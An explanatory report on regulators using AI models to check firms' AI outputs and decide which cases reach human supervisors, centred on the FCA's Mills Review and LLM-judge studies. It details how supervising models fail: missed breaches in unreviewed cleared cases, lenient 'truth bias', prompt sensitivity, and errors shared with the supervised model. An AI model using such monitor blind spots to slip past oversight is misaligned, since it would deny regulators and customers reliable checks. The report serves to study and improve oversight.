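# Can regulators rely on AI to supervise AI output and choose which cases need human judgement?

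## How a regulator could use AI to supervise AI

In AI supervision of AI, a regulator uses one AI model to check what other AI models produce. Firms and public bodies now use AI to answer customers, draft advice and make decisions, and they generate far more output than a regulator's staff could read. The regulator's model reads it first, closes the cases that look acceptable and sends the rest to a person.

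One detailed proposal comes from a review that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in July 2026. The FCA regulates how British financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets, and its board commissioned the review from Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. The review, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), recommends that the FCA consider building an "agentic supervisory model". "Agentic" refers to AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to pursue a goal through several steps.

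At present, firms interpret their obligations, assemble evidence, submit returns and answer follow-up questions, while supervisors read the material and decide whether to go further. In Mills's model, AI agents would take over much of the reading. They would sort submissions, test the evidence against the FCA's expectations, draft requests for more information, keep logs of open issues and escalate outliers and exceptions to human supervisors. Later, the FCA's agents might exchange information directly with firms' agents.

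Mills argues for this partly on grounds of efficiency and partly on grounds of speed, since firms and fraudsters will both move faster with AI and a regulator that reviews documents only now and then will fall behind them. Mills also considers harm that no single firm can see. If many lenders rely on the same underlying model and an update slightly changes its behaviour, each lender may notice only a signal too faint to act on, even though the damage across the market is large. Only someone who watches all the lenders at once could spot it. FinTech Global's *Regulators’ AI tools face the accountability test*, which summarises a post by a compliance-software vendor, argues that examiners cannot read a million automated lending decisions but software can. It also asserts that several authorities already use AI to supervise AI, but names none of them.

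Mills mostly describes AI that reads firms' filings and outcome data. That is a different task from judging whether a particular AI output, such as a chatbot's advice to a customer, broke a rule. The two overlap when the data concern decisions made by a firm's AI, but a good record at summarising filings is weak evidence that a model can judge advice.

The FCA has not adopted the model as policy. Mills leaves the decision to the Board and Executive, and the FCA announcement lists all seven of the Review's recommendations as matters for them "to consider". The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, thanked Mills but did not commit to adopting them. The regulator does seem to be heading this way, however. Shortly before the Review came out, its chief executive said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) that the FCA was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale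 markets, with data sets that run to a billion rows a day. Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* reports that the FCA indicated at the launch event that it expects to move towards the supervisory model. In October 2026, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*, the FCA said that it plans to become an "agentic regulator" and automate more of its supervisory work. A draft speech by Rathi that same week was more cautious. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*, the draft described agents that could review cases and flag gaps for staff, left the difficult judgements to human specialists, and gave no timetable.

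### Five roles for the human

Mills uses a five-level scale of autonomy to say how far the FCA should go. The scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues, and each level is named after the person's role. The table compares Mills's examples from retail finance with the corresponding work in supervision.

| Human role | Division of work | Example for a bank customer | Equivalent inside the regulator |
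|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI helps with a defined task on request | Summarises a product's terms | Agents search, summarise, draft and check |
| Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | Compares savings products with the customer | As for operator; Mills treats the two together |
| Consultant | AI takes the lead and asks for guidance | Builds a plan for switching provider and asks for preferences | Agents track risk indicators, link evidence across firms and propose enquiries |
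| Approver | AI prepares actions and a person authorises the key steps | Prepares a transfer for sign-off | Agents prepare findings and information requests for sign-off, and escalate exceptions |
| Observer | AI acts continuously within preset limits and a person monitors the results | Carries out approved actions and logs them | Mills advises the FCA to stop short of this level |

The advice is to develop AI to the "Consultant and Approver levels, not Observer". Human supervisors would remain responsible for key decisions, overseeing the AI and dealing with firms, except for communication between agents.

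The levels are less clearly defined than they appear in the table. In one passage of the Review, the consultant level means that AI recommends and the human decides; in another, AI leads and the human gives guidance, which leaves the human with much less control. Mills also writes of "AI as Approver", although the Review defines the approver as the person. For a regulator, the most important boundary is between approver and observer, and where it falls depends on what counts as an action that needs approval. Sending a firm a formal request clearly counts, but closing a case without doing anything may not.

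### From AI output to audit

Mills describes kinds of work for agents to do. To find out whether such a system is reliable, a regulator has to break it into parts that can fail separately. Suppose a customer asks her bank's chatbot whether she can withdraw money early from a fixed-term savings account. The chatbot tells her she can, free of charge, but the terms of the account impose a penalty.

The chain starts with that answer. The chatbot is the *supervised model*, the AI model whose output the regulator is checking. The bank has to record the answer and hand it over with the account terms, because without the terms nobody could tell that the answer was wrong. Mills stresses that regulators depend on firms for timely, structured data. The regulator also has to decide what counts as a "case", which could be one answer, a whole conversation or everything the bank told that customer in a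 year. The choice matters because answers that are harmless individually can still mislead when taken together.

The answer, the terms and the relevant rule then go to the *supervising model*, the AI model that checks the output. It either flags the answer as a breach or passes it, and may add a reason and a confidence score.

A routing rule then determines, based on the verdict, whether a person sees the case or it closes without one. This sorting is called *triage*, and sending a case to a human reviewer is called *escalation*. In the simplest version, every flagged case goes to a person and every passed case closes. A regulator could also escalate low-confidence passes, or every answer about debt, whatever the verdict. People choose the rule as a matter of policy. With the same supervising model, one rule might send a twentieth of all cases to staff and another a fifth. The share of cases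 that the model decides without escalation is the system's *coverage*, and the cases the system closes without any person looking at them are *cleared cases*.

The human reviewer receives the chatbot's answer, the verdict and the evidence, then agrees with the verdict or overrules it. The Mills Review warns that human oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output. The warning is about firms, but the Review holds the FCA's own AI to the same standards, so it applies to the regulator too.

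After review, someone decides whether to close the case, ask the bank for an explanation, or intervene. At the approver level, an agent may already have drafted the letter, and a person authorises it. The law requires a person to make some of these decisions, however high the model's confidence is.

The last part is the audit. Staff draw cases at random (the *audit sample*) for full human review, regardless of the model's output. The other human reviewers see only the cases the routing rule sends them, but an audit that includes cleared cases lets staff check those that were not sent. Mills lists "audit and escalation protocols" among the investments the FCA would need to make, but doesn't specify a sample size or an error rate for the agents to meet.

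### A million outputs

The supervising model can make two kinds of error, and their consequences differ so much that a single accuracy figure is misleading. The hypothetical figures below illustrate this.

A regulator collects 1,000,000 outputs from firms' chatbots. Of these, 1% (the *base rate*) are real breaches, which gives 10,000 breaches and 990,000 acceptable outputs. The supervising model flags 90% of the real breaches (its *sensitivity*) and passes 95% of the acceptable outputs (its *specificity*). Under a simple routing rule, the regulator sends flagged outputs to people and closes the rest.

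| | Model flags the output | Model passes the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real breach | 9,000 true flags | 1,000 misses | 10,000 |
| Acceptable output | 49,500 false alarms | 940,500 correct passes | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 cases for reviewers | 941,500 cleared cases | 1,000,000 |

A *miss* is a real breach that the supervising model passes. A *false alarm* is an acceptable output that it flags. Here the model produces 1,000 misses and 49,500 false alarms. Only 9,000 of its 58,500 flags, about 15%, are real breaches.

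That figure surprises people who have just heard that the model is right 90% or 95% of the time. The explanation lies in the base rate. Acceptable outputs outnumber breaches by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group produces more flags than a high success rate on the small one. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *p* the specificity, the share of flags that are real is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)),

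which here comes to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 0.154. The same model looks very different when breaches are rarer or more common:

| Base rate | True flags | False alarms | Misses | Share of flags that are real | Review time at five minutes a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 100 | 1.8% | 4,238 hours |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 1,000 | 15.4% | 4,875 hours |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 10,000 | 66.7% | 11,250 hours |

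A regulator that tests a supervising model on a set of examples in which half are breaches will therefore overestimate how reliable the model's flags will be in practice. With these error rates, about 95% of the flags in such a test would be real. In ordinary traffic, most of the same model's flags would be false alarms.

Reviewing the 58,500 flags in the main example at five minutes each would take 4,875 hours, or about three people's full-time work if each works 1,600 hours a year. They would spend roughly 4,125 of those hours on outputs with nothing wrong with them. Reading all million outputs would take more than 83,000 hours, or about 52 people's full-time work. The simplest argument for the system is that three people using it would find 9,000 of the 10,000 breaches, provided that they judge the flags correctly, but would find only about 585 if they spent the same hours reading outputs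 at random.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model supervises. The supervising model gives the right verdict on 94.95% of outputs. Because 99% of outputs are acceptable, a model that passed everything would be right 99% of the time, but it would miss every breach.

The regulator can also set the model to flag more readily, which reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose this raises sensitivity to 99% and lowers specificity to 80%. Misses fall from 1,000 to 100, but false alarms rise to 198,000 and review time rises to 17,325 hours. Under the first setting, reviewers spent about half an hour for each breach they found. Each of the 900 additional breaches takes nearly 14 hours. Whether that time is well spent depends on the breach, not on the model. It probably is for advice that could lose someone their pension, and probably isn't for a missing line in a disclosure.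 A regulator with three reviewers may not have the budget for the extra review in either case.

### The cases nobody sees

In the main example, only about one in 940 cleared cases is a breach, compared with one in 100 among all cases. The cleared cases nevertheless deserve more of a regulator's attention than the flagged ones.

The reason is that if a person must approve every adverse action, that person reviews only the cases the model flags. A false alarm wastes five minutes of the reviewer's time, but a careful reviewer will reject it before it can hurt a firm. The model decides alone only when it lets something through, so all the errors it makes unsupervised are misses. Human approval of enforcement action therefore doesn't protect the customer with the savings account if the supervising model passed the chatbot's answer.

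This affects the advice to stop at the approver level, where agents escalate "outliers or exceptions" and presumably no supervisor looks at the rest. The person is an approver only for the flagged cases. For the rest, the system acts continuously within limits that people set beforehand, and people at most monitor the results, which is how Mills defines the observer. A regulator could require sign-off for each clearance, but it would then be back to reading a million outputs.

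A fair reply is that nobody reads the million outputs today either. Supervision is already episodic, as Mills says, and staff would never have found most of the breaches that the model misses. On that view, a cleared case is no worse off than before, and 9,000 breaches have come to light. The reply fails if clearance changes anything else, for example if the regulator cuts its other checks because the model is running, or if a firm treats the absence of a flag as a sign of approval. It is also weak where a pass gives a firm permission to operate. Mills wants AI to speed up authorisation, the process by which the FCA admits firms to the market. A model that wrongly passed an application would expose customers to an unfit firm that the old process might have rejected.

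Misses are also hard to count. Reviewers who check the flagged outputs learn how many are real breaches, but they can't work out the model's sensitivity because they never see the breaches it missed. Suppose the million outputs contained 30,000 breaches instead of 10,000, and the model still flagged 9,000 of them along with 49,500 acceptable outputs. The reviewers' records would be identical, but sensitivity would be 30% instead of 90%, and the cleared cases would include 21,000 breaches instead of 1,000. Complaints might eventually reveal the difference, but only where customers realise that something has gone wrong.

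The misses may also be unevenly distributed. A supervising model trained on past enforcement cases will focus on areas regulators have already examined, as FinTech Global points out, and will be weakest where new problems are emerging. A thousand misses spread across every product and bank are tolerable for many purposes, but if they all involve one new product, or customers who write in poor English, supervision has failed those customers even though overall sensitivity is still 90%.

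A regulator can directly estimate how many breaches the AI misses by having people read a random sample of the cases it cleared, but this takes a lot of reading. If about one cleared case in 940 contains a breach, a sample of 1,000 takes some 83 hours to review and contains about one missed breach on average. About a third of such samples would contain none.

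## How a supervising model reaches a verdict and how often experts agree

Reviewers who read a sample of the cases a supervising model cleared can count the breaches it missed only if they can recognise a breach. Every test of such a model depends on this ability, because testers compare the model's verdict with a *reference verdict*, an expert human judgement that they treat as correct. When experts disagree, some of the model's apparent errors may be the experts' errors.

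### From text to verdict

Researchers use the term "LLM judge" for a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, that assesses other text. The model receives the case and instructions about what to return in a single request. In *AIReg-Bench*, for instance, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) gave models an outline of an AI system, one article of the EU's AI Act and an extract from the system's documentation, and asked for a score from 1 to 5 and a written explanation. Ordinary software then extracts the label or score from the reply.

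A score alone is of little use to whoever handles the case next. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) want an automated checker to name the provision that a system breaches and show where the breach is. They intend this information for a second program that repairs the fault, but a human reviewer with five minutes per case needs it too.

The FCA requires financial promotions to be fair, clear and not misleading. Suppose a firm's AI writes an advertisement for a property bond. The headline reads "Earn 8% a year", and small print at the foot warns that investors could lose money. The product terms describe 8% as a target.

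A regulator could ask the supervising model a single question: is this promotion fair, clear and not misleading? The model might flag the advertisement because the warning is tiny, or pass it because there is a warning. Neither verdict would show how the model weighed the one against the other. A checklist breaks the rule into smaller questions:

| Question | What the model needs to see | Answer here |
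|---|---|---|
| Does the promotion state a benefit, such as a return? | The text | Yes, 8% a year |
| Does it state the main risk? | The text | Yes, at the foot |
| Is the risk warning prominent enough beside the benefit? | The layout the customer saw | No |
| Do the product terms support every factual claim? | The terms | No, 8% is only a target |
| Would a typical recipient understand that they could lose money? | Who received it | Unclear |

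If a "no" to any of the last four questions triggers a flag, this advertisement gets one. The reviewer can check the fourth answer against the terms in seconds. Testers can also score the model on each question separately, which matters because a model may handle one criterion well and another badly. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on testing AI medical opinions, describes a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five LLM judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends validating a judge on each criterion.

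However, a checklist covers only the problems its writers foresaw. An advertisement could pass all five questions and still mislead by making a risky bond look like a savings account, so a regulator would probably want to keep an overall question at the end. The checklist also requires judgement. Two supervisors can disagree about what is "prominent enough", and the model can't assess prominence at all if the firm supplied the words without the layout.

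### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of a judge is *raw agreement*, the share of cases in which its verdict matches the reference verdict. Like overall accuracy, it can be high for a useless model when breaches are rare. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *A* is the raw agreement and *C* is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them flags, then

kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

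Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows kappa for hypothetical models, including the one from the million-output example, which flags 90% of breaches and passes 95% of acceptable outputs.

| Supervising model | Base rate | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Breaches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 1% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0 | None |
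| Flags 1% of cases at random | 1% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0 | 1% |
| Model from the example | 1% | 95.0% | 93.3% | 0.25 | 90% |
| Same model | 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 0.85 | 90% |

When 1% of cases are breaches, the only useful model has the lowest raw agreement. It has a higher kappa than the useless models, but kappa also depends on how common breaches are. The same model has a kappa of 0.25 on ordinary traffic and 0.85 on a test set in which half the cases are breaches. A regulator therefore needs sensitivity and specificity as well, and should be wary of comparing kappas from data sets with different proportions of breaches.

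Published results often give only raw agreement. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a GPT-5.4-mini judge gave the same mark as trained annotators on 3,685 of 3,864 items, or 95.4%. The significance of that figure depends on how many items the annotators marked as failures. Chance-corrected scores can fall sharply when the material changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when validating medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the concepts had been altered.

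### Six legal experts and ten models

AIReg-Bench, first released in October 2025, tests whether models can assess compliance with AI regulation. Marino, Hunter and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 120 extracts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems. The systems covered eight uses that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring, and each extract dealt with one of five articles of the Act. The researchers aimed for compliance in a third of the extracts and introduced subtle violations into the rest.

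Six people with legal training labelled the extracts: two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a student. Each extract went to three of them, who scored the probability of compliance from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two raters. Marino and colleagues call that moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the variation came from two annotators, one who scored about 0.9 points low on average and another who scored 0.6 points high. Without those two, alpha would have been 0.786. The worst disagreement was over an extract about risk management in credit scoring, which one expert scored 1 and the other two scored 5.

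The researchers compared ten models with the median expert score, using a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in score more than small ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 0.863. It matched the median exactly on 60% of extracts and came within one point on all but seven. GPT-5 scored 0.849. The weakest model, o3-mini, scored 0.624 and was far too lenient, rating compliance above the expert median on 54% of extracts and below it on under 2%. A supervising model with this tendency would miss breaches. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to be too strict, which would produce false alarms.

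Telling GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair" cut its average overrating from 0.46 points to 0.13, but also lowered its kappa from 0.775 to 0.722. Withholding the text of the article lowered kappa more, to 0.654. A regulator should therefore supply the text of the rule rather than rely on the model's recall.

The figures 0.863 and 0.651 do not show that the best model agrees with the experts better than they agree with one another. The two statistics differ in kind, and the model was compared with the experts' median, which smooths out individual quirks and so is an easier target than any single expert had. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, corrected for the easier target in three existing tests of LLM judges on software tasks, such as rating summaries of code. They scored each human rater against the median of the other raters, so that people and models faced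 similar targets. In all three tests, the judge that the original researchers had ranked best fell below the human baseline.

Marino and colleagues also ran their own, fairer test on 60 items, checking whether a model came closer to the remaining annotators than the human it would replace did. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed as a replacement for all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none. So at least one model from 2025 could stand in for a legally trained annotator on this task. However, the task was to read a provider's description of an AI system, which is closer to reading a firm's filings than to judging what a chatbot told a customer.

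### Small models as judges

Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, had models judge individual AI responses, which is closer to the savings-account example. The paper describes GOVLLM, an open-source system that uses small models on an organisation's own computers to monitor AI output for compliance. The test set has 49 prompt-response pairs covering transparency, human oversight, data privacy, manipulation and prompt injection (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions). For each pair, a model answers four yes-or-no questions. Dussert based the expected answers on sources such as guidance from French regulators, but independent experts have not yet validated them.

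The best of the four models, Microsoft's phi4-mini, gave the expected answer 69.1% of the time, averaged over three orderings of the questions. Mistral's 7B model did so 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Dussert puts the margin of error at about 15 percentage points either way for a single criterion, and nearer 30 if the four answers about a case tend to be right or wrong together. The ranking of the models is therefore less informative than how they failed.

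Dussert identifies three failure modes. The first is "truth bias", in which the models tended to answer "true" whatever the response contained when "true" meant compliant. The second is contradiction between a model's reasons and its label, such as writing that a response does not mention its limitations and then marking it compliant. The third is sensitivity to the answer format. In one version that forced a choice between two options, the models kept picking the first, and one model's agreement on transparency fell to about 37.5%.

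Truth bias is the most dangerous of these in a triage system because it produces misses. Contradictions between a model's reasons and its label are easier to catch, since software can compare the two without a reference verdict. Dussert's software searches the reasons for words such as "fails" and "missing", but this also raises false alarms over phrases like "no unexplained acronyms". Such a check can't catch a wrong verdict when the reasons support it. Mistral's model gave reasons that supported its verdict 93% of the time, yet about half its verdicts were wrong.

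These models have between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and run on a laptop. Their results are a reason for caution about using small models that were not trained as judges, but do not show what frontier models can do.

### What current models can do

*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on a task much like a regulator's. The researchers simulated 318 customer-service conversations in healthcare, insurance and air travel, in which an AI agent was supposed to follow a set of company guidelines. They had secretly altered some of the guidelines, so they knew which of the agent's turns broke which guideline without asking experts. The supervising model had to find the guideline that applied to each turn and decide whether the agent had broken it. The ranges below cover the three industries.

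| Supervising model | Violating turns flagged | Conversations judged correctly throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for this task | 87–89% | 39–51% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 26–32% | 1–2% |

The figures in the second column are much lower because they treat a whole conversation as one case. A conversation has about 17 turns, and one wrong answer anywhere, even naming the wrong guideline for a harmless turn, makes the whole conversation count as wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's sensitivity is close to the 90% assumed in the million-output example. Yang and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by looking for violations that another LLM judge had missed. Real breaches may be easier to spot, and AI companies have released stronger models since.

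The researchers also reviewed GPT-5's mistakes. In 70% of its 256 misses, the model matched the agent's turn to the wrong guideline and so did not detect the violation. In others, it accepted something similar to what the guideline required, such as the agent continuing to talk when it should have transferred the customer to a person. On compliant turns, GPT-5 was often too strict, demanding exact wording that no guideline required. Making a single threshold more lenient or stricter can't fix both problems. Telling the model which guideline applies might prevent many of the misses, but a regulator would then need another way to identify that guideline.

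Training closed most of the gap between small and large models. Qwen3-8B, trained on 1,400 examples from only the airline conversations, flagged more violations than GPT-5 in all three industries. In medicine, *ClinConsensus* (2026) similarly reports that a judge model trained for the task agreed more closely with two groups of physicians than GPT-5.1 did, scoring 0.826 against 0.759 on a scale from 0 to 1.

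LLM judges have had encouraging but uneven results on legal and safety tasks. *EADC* (2026), a test of legal compliance, reports a weighted kappa of 0.79 between its LLM judge and human annotators, but on only 36 responses. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested how well 20 models could identify unsafe conversations between people and AI companions. GPT-4o did best, ahead of the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were both right 83% of the time. A small Llama model was right 26% of the time. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not consistently do better than the others.

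Comparisons with clinicians are also mixed. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared a GPT-4o judge with clinicians in rating how chatbots handled users at risk of suicide. The model's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. When the researchers treated the model as one more rater, the figure was 0.76, within 0.01 of the clinicians' agreement with one another. But *AI Consilium* cites a study by Shi and colleagues in which ratings by more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators.

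Newer models do not necessarily agree more with human judgement. He et al. ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on their three software tests and found no consistent improvement over the older judges. People disagree on criteria such as whether a summary is concise, so there is no correct answer for a more capable model to find.

### Where experts split

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports large disagreement among three psychiatrists who rated 360 AI responses to mental-health questions, even though they used shared instructions and a calibrated rubric. Their reliability on eight criteria ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually regard as the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a regulator would least want errors. Each psychiatrist applied a coherent but different clinical philosophy, so adding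 more raters would not average out the disagreement as it would random error.

A good rubric can confine disagreement to particular questions. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers to questions from a mock Thai bar exam. The official grading rules determined how to grade the ten answers to two of the questions, and the examiners' agreement on those answers (alpha) was 0.75. On the five answers to the third question, alpha was −0.34, worse than chance. The rules didn't cover candidates who reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code. One examiner gave such answers 1 or 2 out of ten, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

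Of the 26 models, 22 graded at or near the level of the majority of examiners, and none reproduced the strict examiner's reading. Three leading models agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.77 over all 15 answers, compared with 0.36 for the examiners. The models had mostly adopted one side of an open question, so their higher agreement doesn't show that they graded better. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that the usual practice of choosing the judge model that agrees best with a panel would screen out any model that took the minority view. The study was small, with 15 answers and three examiners, but this screening effect doesn't depend on its size.

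Agreement with a single expert can even favour the worse model. Suppose that 80 of 100 test cases are clear, experts split evenly on the other 20, and one expert supplies all the reference verdicts. A model that gets every clear case right and agrees with that expert on half the contested ones scores 90%. A model that gets eight clear cases wrong but happens to agree with the expert on every contested one scores 92%, so a regulator choosing by score would buy the second model. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found a loss of this kind in practice. When several ratings of the same item could be correct, the judge selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for multiple correct ratings.

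To test a supervising model, a regulator can have several experts judge each case and keep their verdicts separate. It can then report the model's errors on the clear cases, where the experts agree and a mismatch is a mistake, and compare the model with a held-out expert on the rest. He et al. caution that this comparison can be misleading. If testers select cases *because* the experts disagreed, the experts will score poorly on those cases, and even another human put in the model's place can seem to outperform them.

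Better measurement won't settle some disagreements between experts, because they call for a policy decision. If supervisors disagree about whether small print can balance a headline return, the regulator needs to decide what it expects of firms. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that asking a chatbot what a contested legal word means, as some American judges have done, presupposes one correct answer. A supervising model will return a verdict on the small print even if the regulator hasn't taken a position.

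### Is a consistent model fairer than a varied staff?

Disagreement among experts could be an argument for using the model. If supervisors differ as much as the annotators in AIReg-Bench did, the verdict on a firm depends partly on which supervisor reviews it. A single model would hold every firm to the same standard, and it might also ignore things that sway people. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that researchers had earlier tried on 31 US federal judges. The model responded strongly to precedent but not to whether the case file portrayed the defendant sympathetically, while roughly the opposite was true of the judges.

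The argument depends on the model giving the same verdict whenever the facts and the rule are the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* by having models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe under a written policy. They reworded the policy, and three annotators confirmed that each new version kept the same meaning. They also reran the original wording to measure how often verdicts changed even when the policy text did not.

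Just moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 6.4% to 9.1% of verdicts in three of four smaller models, beyond the changes seen in reruns. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and audit dates changed 2.5% to 10.5%. Rewording the policy changed the verdicts of a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, no more often than rerunning it did. But about 6% of pairs of identical reruns disagreed, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, so two firms with the same conduct could receive different verdicts. That rate is probably lower in ordinary traffic, because Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases. Still, 31% of the changes in GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts were on clear cases under policies with the same meaning.

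The instructions around the policy can also affect the verdict. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of a prompt with the same judge and found that wording alone could change the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. The order of questions in a checklist can matter too. When Dussert shuffled the four questions, phi4-mini's agreement on data privacy fell from 77.5% to 52.5%, while another model improved on the same criterion.

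The models do respond to a policy's content, although features of the policy that should make no difference also affect their verdicts. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, GPT-5.6-sol changed 59% of its verdicts, all from unsafe to safe. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) likewise found that prompt wording shifted models' judgements about rule violations, but that the judgements still followed the rule's text and purpose.

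A regulator can remove much of the variation by using the same prompt, question order and model version for every firm. It could also run each case several times and take the majority verdict, at extra cost. Firms would then face a more uniform standard than a varied staff could offer, which is an advantage on clear cases, but the standard could still be wrong. If the prompt is too lenient, it affects every firm in the market rather than just one supervisor's files, and there is no colleague reaching a different verdict that might lead to a second look.

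On contested cases, the fixed prompt sets a policy that nobody may have chosen deliberately. Posner, who otherwise sees advantages in AI judges, wants people to decide close cases. "I want a human to flip the coin," he said in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, so that others can argue about the result. A regulator that prefers a uniform answer can choose one reading and write it into the rubric, where firms can see and challenge it. It would then need to repeat the rewording test on its own rubric, because a model's sensitivity to rewording can change with the policy. When Weng and colleagues switched to a second policy, the model least affected by rewording under the first became the most affected.

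## Errors that the supervising and supervised models share

A supervising model can treat every firm alike and still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose the bank's chatbot misread an exception in the account terms and told its customer that early withdrawal was free. The supervising model receives the same terms. If it misreads the exception in the same way, it will approve the answer and the case will close.

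Different language models can make the same errors for several reasons. Developers train them on much of the same public text and refine them with similar methods. Two products with different names may run on one supplier's model. Developers also train small models on the answers of large ones, which can pass on the large models' errors as well as their style.

### What a second model adds

Suppose two supervising models check every output. Each misses a share *p* of the breaches, and *c* is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both models miss exactly the same breaches. The share of breaches that both miss is

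*p*² + *c* · *p*(1 − *p*).

If two models each miss 10% of breaches and their errors are independent, 1% of breaches get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a general version of this formula for models with different miss rates *p* and *q*, *pq* + *c*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)), where *c* is the correlation between their errors.

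The table applies the formula to the million-output example, in which each model flags 90% of the 10,000 breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable outputs. It assumes that a flag from either model sends the case to a person and that false alarms are as correlated as misses.

| Supervising models | Breaches missed | False alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1,000 | 49,500 | 4,875 hours |
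| Two models, correlation 0 | 100 | 96,525 | 8,869 hours |
| Two models, correlation 0.25 | 325 | 84,769 | 7,870 hours |
| Two models, correlation 0.5 | 550 | 73,013 | 6,872 hours |
| Two models, correlation 1 | 1,000 | 49,500 | 4,875 hours |

If the correlation between the two models' misses is 0.5, the second model finds 450 more breaches, and each takes about 4.4 hours of extra review. Making the single model flag more readily took nearly 14 hours per additional breach, so a second model can be worth having even when its misses overlap heavily with the first model's. But a regulator that assumed the misses were independent would expect 100 missed breaches when there would actually be 550.

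The same arithmetic applies when one of the two models is the supervised model. Suppose the chatbot and the supervising model would each get 10% of yes-or-no questions about accounts wrong. If their errors are independent, the supervising model accepts 10% of the chatbot's wrong answers. At a correlation of 0.5, it accepts 55%. Its sensitivity might therefore be 90% on errors that testers invented but only 45% on the errors this chatbot makes, which is a good reason to test it on real mistakes by firms' models.

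### Do models make the same mistakes?

Language models give the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. These are not values of *c*, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. On the larger leaderboard, coming from the same company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by about 8.

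Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked right answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong. A regulator whose model is weaker than the firms' models could therefore expect false alarms on answers better than its own model would give.

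Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges more directly. Nine judges marked 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions without an answer key. The researchers measured how far each judge's mistakes overlapped with those of the model it was marking, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes overlapped more with their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because better models deserve better marks, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

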